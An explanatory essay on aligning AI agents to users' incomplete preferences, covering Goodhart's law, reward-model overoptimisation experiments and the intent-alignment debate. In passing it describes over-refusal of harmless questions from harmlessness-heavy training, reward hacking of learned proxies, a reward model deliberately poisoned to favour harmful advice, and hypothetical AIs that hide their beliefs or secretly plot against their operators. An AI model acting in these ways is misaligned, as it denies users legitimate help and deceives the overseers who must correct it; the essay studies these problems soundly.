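# Aligning an Agent to a User's Partial Utility Function Beyond Its Domain of Validity

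## Preferences that cover only part of what an agent can bring about

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much of it starts from the assumption that a person has preferences, which a system can learn and then act to satisfy. But people form preferences only about situations they have lived through, imagined or had to answer questions about, and a model fitted to those preferences is reliable over that range at most. A capable agent can bring about situations well outside it. In those situations, many different accounts of what a person values fit everything she has ever said or done, yet recommend different actions. What it would mean for the agent to be aligned with her there is an open question. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from decision theory, the formal study of preference and choice.

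### Partial utility functions and their extensions

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the person prefers. If the numbers record only her ranking, any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. The standard method for also measuring how much better one outcome is than another uses lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. Its utility is 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

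Both sets of numbers represent the same traveller's preferences. If u represents someone's preferences, then so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. The zero point and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. We fix both by choosing values for two outcomes that she does not rank equally.

Let X be the set of all outcomes an agent could bring about. A partial utility function u assigns values only on some subset of X, its domain, because the user has no settled preference about the rest or because nobody has learned it. The domain of validity is the set of outcomes over which the user's preferences, or a model of them, are reliable. A learned model's domain can be larger than its domain of validity, because the model outputs a score for every outcome in X but its scores are reliable only over a much smaller set.

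An extension of u is a utility function v on all of X with v(x) = u(x) for every x in the domain of u. If at least one outcome lies outside the domain, u has infinitely many extensions, since v can take any value there. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask that a person's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that she could complete them without breaking a rule such as transitivity (if she prefers C to B and B to A, she prefers C to A). This condition guarantees that at least one coherent completion exists, but it doesn't determine which to choose when there are several.

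### Ana's week

A small example makes this concrete. Ana has an AI assistant that arranges her week, and the assistant can choose among four options. Option A is her present routine. Option B is a shorter working week. Under option C she receives an implant that removes the need for sleep, and under option D the assistant writes to her friends in her name. Ana has lived A and has thought B through, so those two lie in the domain. C and D do not. Here are three extensions of her partial utility function, with invented numbers:

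| Option | u1: free time only | u2: free time, and an unaltered body and mind | u3: free time, and personal attention to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present routine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: shorter week | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: implant | 40 | -100 | 3 |
| D: assistant writes to friends | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Best option | C | D | B |

The three functions agree exactly on A and B but disagree about what to do. They can agree on A and B because Ana sleeps and writes her own letters under both. Whatever weight she puts on an unaltered body or on personal attention to friends therefore cancels out of every comparison she has made so far. C and D are the first options that change those features.

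Because the three columns agree on the domain, they also share a common scale. The only rescaling a·u + b that keeps A at 5 and B at 6 has a = 1 and b = 0, so one unit is the step from Ana's present routine to the shorter week. The large numbers can therefore be read in terms of risk. Under u1, Ana would give up a certain shorter week for any chance of the implant better than 1 in 35, with her present routine as the alternative outcome. Under u2, she would refuse the shorter week if it carried more than a 1 in 106 chance of the implant.

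The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that equal utility numbers do not justify comparisons between two people, since one may love the best option while the other merely finds it the least bad. The three columns are competing descriptions of one person, which makes a shared unit more natural, but someone could still object that the step from A to B matters less to Ana if she cares about more things. This objection would affect any rule that adds the columns together, but not which option ranks first within a column.

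### Ignorance and gaps

The table doesn't show why C and D lie outside the domain. Ana may have already decided that she would never have the implant, in which case the problem is ignorance, because she has a preference that the assistant hasn't learned. Or she may never have considered life without sleep and would have no view if someone raised it. In that case there is a gap in her preferences, and the assistant has nothing to learn yet.

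More data can help when the agent doesn't know Ana's preference, because asking her would reveal a preference she already has. When her preferences have a gap, there is nothing yet to reveal. She may well answer anyway, but it is unclear what her answer would be evidence of. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, constructed a case in an Alignment Forum post to put his readers in Ana's position. An AI that runs a company, trained to raise its share price, makes semi-sentient teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans them and the company closes. The shareholders keep the only specimens, which turn out to be excellent companions and bring their owners status. We can estimate whether the shareholders came out ahead by comparing the bears' value to them with the value of the lost shares. But few people have had any occasion to think about whether it was wrong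 to make the bears. That question falls outside what Armstrong calls the human training distribution, the real and imagined situations over which people have firm or vague preferences.

People can still reach a verdict on the bears, but Armstrong argues that it may depend on which analogies come to mind first and how they heard about the case. Ana might likewise say yes to the implant if she hears about it from a friend who has one, but no if a surgeon starts with the complications. Asking her ten more times would produce more answers, but she has no earlier preference for them to converge on. Armstrong adds that values in such cases are under-defined rather than wholly undefined. People's extrapolations vary, but they seldom end in disaster, and hardly anyone concludes that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. So a gap in someone's preferences need not leave every way of filling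 it equally open.

Amartya Sen distinguishes tentative from assertive incompleteness. As Gray defines the terms in the lecture slides *Optimization and Maximization*, incompleteness is tentative when a person has not yet definitively compared two options and assertive when she denies that they are comparable. Both count as gaps here because they describe the person's state, whereas ignorance is a fact about the agent. The difference still affects what to do about a gap. If Ana only needs information and time, waiting has some value. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) models a person who does not expect to be able to compare the options even when she has to choose. Waiting then gains her nothing, and she may prefer never to have had the extra option.

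Whether Ana's preferences have gaps depends on what a preference is. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and many of them think rationality does not require anyone to have a judgement about everything. On the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists, a preference is a disposition to choose, so Ana has a preference about every pair of options, because she will pick something if pressed. The first view seems safer for an assistant that can influence Ana. If the assistant got her to say yes to the implant by choosing who described it to her, the revealed-preference theory would imply that the assistant had found out what she wanted.

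A person may have to choose before she has finished judging, which *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) calls "decisional inescapability". The assistant also has to choose, because leaving Ana's week alone means choosing A. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that an AI assistant must handle both uncertainty about its user's utilities and incomplete preferences.

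Even where the problem is only ignorance, the data must be of the right kind. Ten more years of data on Ana's ordinary weeks would not distinguish u1 from u2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies this problem in general for reward functions, the scores that a learning system is trained to maximise. Often, several reward functions fit a given source of data, even when the data are infinite. This does no harm if they all lead to the same outcomes, as they do for Ana while the assistant can arrange only A or B.

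*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a system that learns in one environment and then acts in another, where some actions have different consequences. Suppose the training data depend only on the average reward of each action over the states it may lead to. The paper shows that for any true reward function there is then another that fits the training data equally well but can have any value for the actions whose consequences have changed.

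### How far a learned preference carries

A domain of validity is wider than the set of things a person has answered questions about, and it is hard to tell from the answers alone where it ends. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an example in which a system repeatedly asks a listener which of two rap songs she likes better and fits a reward function to her answers. The system can use that function to choose operas for her only if the same features explain her taste in both genres; otherwise, it needs data on each.

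Suppose a user prefers rap with dense wordplay. She may love wordplay in any genre, in which case she should enjoy a comic opera with a quick libretto. Or she may listen to opera for the voices and not follow the words. Her choices among rap songs fit both explanations equally well, no matter how many we observe, but a few choices between operas would start to show which is right. Her utility function may still work well on a thousand rap songs she has never heard. It remains valid as long as the same features explain what she likes.

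Attitudes to risk, which Clatterbuck and colleagues study, look like an intermediate case. They cite survey research in which a single component explains about 60 percent of the variation in risk attitudes, which suggests a general trait that carries over between areas of life. Yet the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and the researchers still worry about overgeneralising. An assistant that learned Ana's caution from her investments would have some evidence of how early she likes to get to the airport, but could easily get it wrong.

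### Why optimisation leads out of the domain

An agent that looks for the highest learned score compares every outcome it can reach. Most of the problems described here would matter little if it considered only familiar ones. Checks against the person's own judgements have removed the large errors inside the domain. Nobody has checked the scores outside it, so they can be far too high or far too low, and choosing the highest score favours outcomes whose scores are too high. An assistant that has learned u1 makes no error on A or B, whichever of the three extensions is correct. If the correct one is u2, the assistant's score for C is 140 units too high, and it chooses C.

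This is a form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) divides the law into four mechanisms, and the one that applies here is extremal Goodhart. Worlds where a proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary worlds where people saw it correlate with the goal. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

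Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version, in which a proxy and a goal follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation and means of zero, and only points inside some large circle around the mean are possible. Suppose we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value. As the number of draws grows, the chosen point's proxy and goal values both rise at first. With enough draws, however, the circle's boundary determines the outcome instead of the correlation, and the chosen point ends up near the place on the circle where the proxy is highest and the goal is back at zero.

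Extremal Goodhart differs from ordinary noise, which Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart. If a proxy is the goal plus random error, the highest-scoring option will turn out somewhat worse than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice. Under extremal Goodhart it may be a terrible choice, so Garrabrant suggests taking an option that scores high, but not so high that it belongs to a drastically different domain from the one in which the proxy was learned. The change can also come with little warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares it to the difference between interpolating among known points and extrapolating past them.

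*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two forms of the extremal mechanism. In model insufficiency, someone fits a simple curve in a region where the more complicated terms are too small to notice, and selection then moves to a region where those terms are large. The assistant that learned u1 when u2 was correct has this problem, because it left out a feature that had never varied. In a change of regime, the learned relationship is correct for the observed region, but a different one holds elsewhere. For example, Ana might welcome free time up to some number of hours and find it a burden beyond that. In language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) attributes much of the measured damage from over-optimising a learned score to the extremal mechanism.

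How much damage to expect depends on how wrong the score can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, roughly on how rare very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They find that the nature of the effect doesn't change when both have light tails, and they give a case of over-optimisation when the discrepancy has a heavy tail. For Ana's assistant, the relevant errors lie outside the domain, so data from inside it give little idea of their size.

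All of this mathematics assumes a true goal that assigns a value to every outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant define theirs on every possible state of the system, which fits the case where Ana has an opinion of the implant and the assistant's score fails to reflect it. If she has no opinion, there is nothing for the score of 40 to reflect. An assistant that goes ahead with the implant then decides a question that Ana had not decided, and if she later says she is glad of it, that does not show that she wanted it beforehand.

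## Learned reward models outside their training data

Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, rather than writing down a utility function for a system to maximise. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how good the response is. The developers then adjust a language model to produce responses with high scores. Most measurements of what happens when an optimiser leaves the domain of validity come from these systems, because they are easy to build and test.

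### How comparisons determine the scores

Each training example consists of a prompt x and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

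P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂. If the scores are equal, the annotator picks each response half the time. If they differ by 1, she picks the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

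The formula uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero level of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. The unit does have a behavioural meaning, since it reflects how consistently a person chooses rather than which gambles she would accept, as in the lottery method.

Suppose Ana's assistant has recorded a thousand of her choices between her present routine (A) and the shorter week (B). All three of her candidate utility functions put B one unit above A, so they all predict that she picks B 73 percent of the time, and they have the same loss. More choices between A and B cannot separate them, because the loss contains no term for the implant (C) or the letters (D). A single choice between B and C would be far more useful. The implant is 34 units better than the shorter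 week under u1 and 106 units worse under u2, so she would almost certainly choose the implant if u1 is correct and the shorter week if u2 is.

A trained network still outputs a score for C, but that score depends on whatever else shaped the network, such as its architecture, its earlier training and the random choices made during training. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers trained ten reward models from the same starting point on the same preference dataset, then had all ten score the same test responses. The variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14 across responses, with a mean above 4. Some of this variance could come from harmless differences in the models' zero points, but the gaps between a model's scores for different responses also varied substantially from model to model.

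### The gold-model experiment of 2022

Measuring overoptimisation directly is expensive because people have to judge a language model's responses repeatedly as optimisation proceeds. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

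The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly updates the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Both methods move the system away from its original behaviour, and the researchers measured how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. If π₀ is the original policy and π the optimised one, then

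KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. This is the average, over what the new policy does, of the log of how much more likely the new policy is to do it. It is zero when the two policies are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An assistant that used to choose the implant once in a million weeks and now always chooses it has moved by log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence during training as a safeguard.

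Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold score of the original policy to zero. These two formulas then fitted the average gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains wear off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

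The researchers chose both formulas after trying several, so some caution is warranted. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the same number of nats represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

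One of the prompts included in the experiment's averages was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" from 10 responses, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it selected a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34.

Ordinary noise in the proxy (regressional Goodhart) would not produce such a fall on average. The researchers prove that if the noise is independent of the gold score and both are normally distributed, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. They therefore attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart.

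Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold score peaked higher. The coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for a new proxy. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs. Using 8,000 different comparisons gave a clear improvement, but going over 2,000 comparisons four times gave none. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

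The shape of the curve doesn't seem to depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and it uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold model's scores. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact formula may matter less than the fact that win rates rise and then fall.

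### Why low training error does not guarantee low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and co-authors, proves that a reward model's low average error on its training distribution does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option chosen.

Ana's week shows why. Without the letters, the assistant can choose among A, B and C. Suppose that u2 is correct, that the assistant has learned u1, and that its training data are split evenly between A and B except for one example in a million, which concerns C, the implant. The assistant's only error is that it overrates the implant by 140 units. Its average error over the training distribution is therefore 140 divided by a million, or 0.00014 units, which would be an excellent result on any test that uses similar data. But the assistant still picks the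 implant, which is worth −100, over the shorter week, which is worth 6, so its regret is 106 units. If the implant came up once in a billion examples, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would still be 106.

A low average error does limit the assistant's regret if the training data cover every option well enough. Suppose every option makes up at least a share p of the training distribution, and the average error is ε. The assistant picks a worse option only if it scores that option too high, the best option too low, or both, so its regret is at most the sum of those two errors. Each error contributes at least p times its size to the average, so their sum cannot exceed ε/p. In the example, ε/p is 140 and the actual regret is 106. To guarantee Ana a regret below one unit, the average error would have to be below one millionth of a unit. A language model can write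 more different responses than any dataset could contain, so p is effectively zero for almost all of them.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for language models trained with a KL penalty. The bound on regret depends on the reward model's error on the data and on a coverage factor, which measures how poorly the data cover a range of policies between the one the learned reward produces and the one the true reward would produce. If rewards are bounded, so is the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

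A large upper bound doesn't prove that anything will go wrong, since a better learning method might avoid the problem. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that no method avoids it in the worst case. For every learner, some true reward forces regret of at least the order of √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks with more data, where C is a coverage coefficient and ε is now the average squared error. In Ana's case, ε is 140² divided by a million. If we take C to be a million, the inverse of the implant's share of the data, √(Cε) is again 140. But this worst-case reward need not resemble anything a person would want, and how often real reward models fail in this way has to be measured by experiment.

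### Recent reward models under shift and optimisation

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design on a larger scale to measure how much additional data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A curve proportional to log M fitted nearly as well, but curves proportional to M or its square root fitted far worse.

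They also derive this slow growth from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. A dataset of m comparisons covers at most 2m responses and carries no information about any others, so a policy that picks one of the others earns only the average reward in expectation. The best a policy can do is pick the top response among those compared, and the largest of 2m normal draws lies only about √(2 log(2m)) standard deviations above the mean. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain in this model by about 37 percent.

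The independence assumption is strong because it rules out learning about one response from another, which is the purpose of a reward model. Real proxies were useful on the new prompts, so they must transfer something. The agreement between theory and experiment may therefore have another cause, but it gives little reason to expect that more comparisons of the same kind will move the peak much further out.

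Ordinary accuracy tests may not show how a reward model will behave under optimisation. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly because leading reward models were scoring so well on the original RewardBench. Its 1,865 prompts are mostly unreleased questions from real users, and a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The researchers then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from other benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well (correlation 0.87).

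In reinforcement learning, by contrast, among 17 reward models, those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark trained about equally good language models. Some of the top scorers did much worse when they were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. One possible reason for the contrast is that choosing the best of 16 responses moves a policy less than 2 nats from the original language model, so the reward model mostly judges text that the original would often have written anyway.

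*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports cases where more accurate reward models produced worse results when used for training. The reward models compared pairs of short stories and gave their verdicts in words. One kind wrote out its reasoning first, and the other gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes supplied the labels, and the reasoning reward models agreed with it more often at every size. But story-writing models trained with the verdict-only reward models reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, though the uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero in only five. Since the two kinds of reward model were also trained by different methods, the result doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

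In a clear case of overoptimisation from the same study, a story-writing model trained by a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a model whose judge had received no special training. But overoptimisation did not appear everywhere. Loosening the constraint that kept a story-writing model close to its starting point raised its peak gold rating from 357 at the tightest setting to 1,122 at the loosest.

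*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that language models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model, not used in training, penalised them. Refusals were presumably often the good responses in the training data because many of the prompts were dangerous. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3 to 65.69 percent.

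How well a reward model generalizes depends a good deal on what changes. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests one that scores a robot's progress from camera images. One kind of change lowered its pairwise accuracy by only 0.002. When it was trained on a robot opening a drawer and had to score one closing it, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, which is about chance. Its rank correlation with the true reward fell less steeply, from 0.82 to 0.47, so it still got some of the ordering right. The training set was small, and a larger one with more tasks might have led to better results.

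Some reward models hold up well outside their training data. *SoliReward* (2025), which scores generated videos for problems including physical errors and deformed objects, reached 78.48 percent accuracy on held-out data from its own training set and 80.08 percent on data from a different distribution. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't mean the model is better on unfamiliar data, but there is no sign of a large drop in accuracy. Deformed objects probably look wrong for much the same reasons in most videos, which may explain the result.

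Training a reward model to favour harmful advice in one field can make it favour harmful advice in others. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started with a strong reward model that never scored the harmful response higher in their tests of everyday advice. They trained it further on 1,000 pairs, all from a single field, either medicine or finance, in which the label favoured harmful advice. The model then scored harmful advice above sound advice in 86 percent of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home safety, after medical training, and in 97 percent after financial training. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points. A control model, trained on polite and less polite versions of sound medical advice, still scored the sound response higher in about 90 percent of pairs.

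The medical pairs fit two rules equally well, one that favours harmful advice in every field and one that favours it only in medicine. The pairs gave no more support to the broad rule, but the network mostly followed it. Puri and Prakash corrupted the labels on purpose, so their result provides little evidence about how often this happens by accident, but it shows that a reward model can confidently and consistently extend a preference across many fields in a way that its users would reject.

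### What a gold model leaves out

Most of these studies use a larger model or a fixed set of labels as the ground truth, which can itself be wrong. In the 2022 riddle, the proxy ranked a sentence about a pothole highest of 30,000 responses, and the gold model scored that sentence 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge". Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their design misses any mismatch between the gold labels and what people intend.

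Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with Reddit's voters on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human stories, but they also caution that they had no evidence it still tracked human taste on the stories their optimised models wrote. In one setting where training used a verdict-only judge, 94 percent of the stories at the peak of the gold rating opened with the same line. When the researchers had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

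A perfect gold model would remove these errors, but the studies would still cover only half of the problem, because they measure the consequences of ignorance and not of gaps in the user's preferences. A gold model, like the true goal in the mathematics of Goodhart's law, assigns a value to everything, so wherever a proxy differs from it, the proxy has failed to learn the correct answer. In the example of Ana's week, we could use u2 as the gold model, train the assistant on choices between A and B, and measure its error exactly. But if Ana has no view of the implant, there is no gold score for the implant, and we cannot run the experiment.

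Replacing the gold model with real people would not alone fix this. People answer even when they have no settled preference, and the Bradley–Terry formula has no way to record that. If many such answers split evenly, the fitted scores come out equal, as they would if everyone were indifferent or if two equal camps firmly disagreed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that a reward model trained on pooled data cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That seems too strong for two responses that many people have compared, since a unanimous vote would push their scores apart.

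RewardBench 2 comes closest to testing for this, with a set of questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. But this tests for indifference, which is a settled preference. If Ana has never thought about living without sleep, she does not regard the implant and the shorter week as equally good.

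The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to pause training periodically, collect fresh comparisons of the language model's current responses, and retrain the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate from their formula that splitting a run of length d into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, if the coefficients stay the same from round to round. If people already have preferences about the new responses, each round extends the reward model's domain to cover them. If they don't, they form opinions on the spot, perhaps influenced by the responses they have just read, and the reward model learns those instead.

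## An agent that tries to do what the user wants

An agent that maximises a fixed score will keep acting on the score's errors, however much damage they do. We could instead judge an agent by its motives. An assistant that means to help Ana but has misread what she wants would then count as aligned with her but mistaken, and it would have a reason to correct the mistake. Alignment researchers have argued about this idea since 2018, mostly online and in public, and some of their sharpest exchanges concern cases that the user's wants don't cover.

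### Christiano's definition

In April 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined an AI A as aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this intent alignment because other researchers used "alignment" more broadly. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as she can to help H. He counts her as aligned even if she misunderstands an instruction, overlooks a side effect, or notices the side effect but doesn't know that H would mind it. Under this definition, knowing more about H would make her better at her job without making her more aligned.

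Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the de re reading, the claim means that A is trying to get the particular thing H in fact wants, which is false because H wants oranges. On the de dicto reading, A's aim is to get whatever H wants, and apples are only its current guess, so the claim is true. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so A is aligned by his definition.

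The two kinds of aim lead to different behaviour once the agent learns that H prefers oranges. An agent that simply wants apples will ignore this, while an agent that aims at whatever H wants will buy oranges next time. The second agent will also consider asking H first, depending on how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be.

In a discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano said that an AI that fails to realise it is wrong to run simulations of suffering minds makes a moral error but is still aligned. He considered an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone misaligned, because it knows its operator doesn't want this, which is why it keeps the plot secret. So an agent violates the definition when it acts against its own beliefs about what H wants.

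Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. We cannot infer an AI's motives from the objective that its training optimised, just as we cannot infer that people want to maximise their reproductive fitness because evolution selected them for it. He calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. The phrase is clear enough in the fruit example, because H has a preference that A is wrong about. But if Ana's preferences do not cover the implant, she has no preference there for the assistant to be wrong about.

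### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the definition as a new way to divide up the problem. The older way is to define the behaviour we want, for example with a utility function, and then build something that optimises it. In Christiano's approach, we first build a system that tries to help and then make it competent enough to succeed.

Shah gave several reasons for preferring the second division. Goodhart's law suggests that optimising even a slightly wrong definition could end very badly, whereas he expects a well-motivated system's incompetence to lead mostly to small problems. He could easily imagine a person who honestly tries to help him, but not one who could work out the best behaviour for his goals or carry it out. The second division also leaves room for the system and the person to interact. Finally, researchers had long modelled AI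 systems as maximisers of expected utility, with many negative results and few positive ones. He conceded that the division is informal, and that many researchers expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave like a maximiser anyway.

The first reason matters most outside the domain of validity. An assistant that maximises u1 books the implant and has no reason to hesitate. One that is trying to help Ana might, if it is competent enough, notice that she has never discussed surgery and that people often have strong feelings about it.

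Dai objected that the split puts some problems he finds urgent into the competence half, where they look less important. These problems include helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation. Christiano later agreed that nobody should use a definition to rank research problems.

Dai also doubted that the two halves can be fully separated. If we had the right utility function, we could give it to each more capable optimiser, but a good motive is harder to transfer. Suppose we build a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H, and make it more capable by letting it put questions to a superintelligent system. The imitation asks a careless question, and while answering it the other system starts to optimise for something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation meant no harm. Dai replied that the system as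 a whole was no longer trying to do what H wants. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. On that view, intent alignment depends partly on the situation, so observing good motives in familiar situations is limited evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Alignment and philosophical competence may work against each other. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that an AI trained to align with humans may suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on whether it should be aligned with them. Or it may recognise that it is wrong to be so certain that it should, and hide this belief. Such distortions would do the most harm in an assistant whose user has gaps in her values, because that assistant would need to reason well about values.

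### Where a mistake about wants ends

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, tested the definition on inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers the reward function that best explains a person's observed behaviour, given an assumed model of how people choose. If the model is bad, the inferred reward function may be entirely wrong. Kosoy asked whether the system is then still trying to do what the user wants but mistaken about what that is, and how to distinguish such a mistake from optimising something unrelated. She concluded that intent alignment seems to depend on how we interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

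Shah replied that the system she describes is not intent aligned and, even more clearly, not corrigible. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. He thought someone with all the facts about a case could usually tell, though some cases would remain ambiguous. Christiano had earlier told Dai that no AI will know everything relevant about our preferences, so any usable definition has to tolerate some errors, and there may be no sharp line between success and failure.

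An agent can keep learning what the user wants and still do almost anything. Kosoy describes one whose model of the world contains a symbol for the "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. The agent maximises the expected value of that reward, so anything bad it does is an innocent mistake. What it does depends on its prior, the probabilities it gives to different hypotheses before it sees any evidence. We might therefore need more than a test of whether new evidence would change the agent's mind. Such a test would only exclude systems that infer a reward function once and then ignore everything the user does, which pursue that function even if their designers hoped it would be what she wants.

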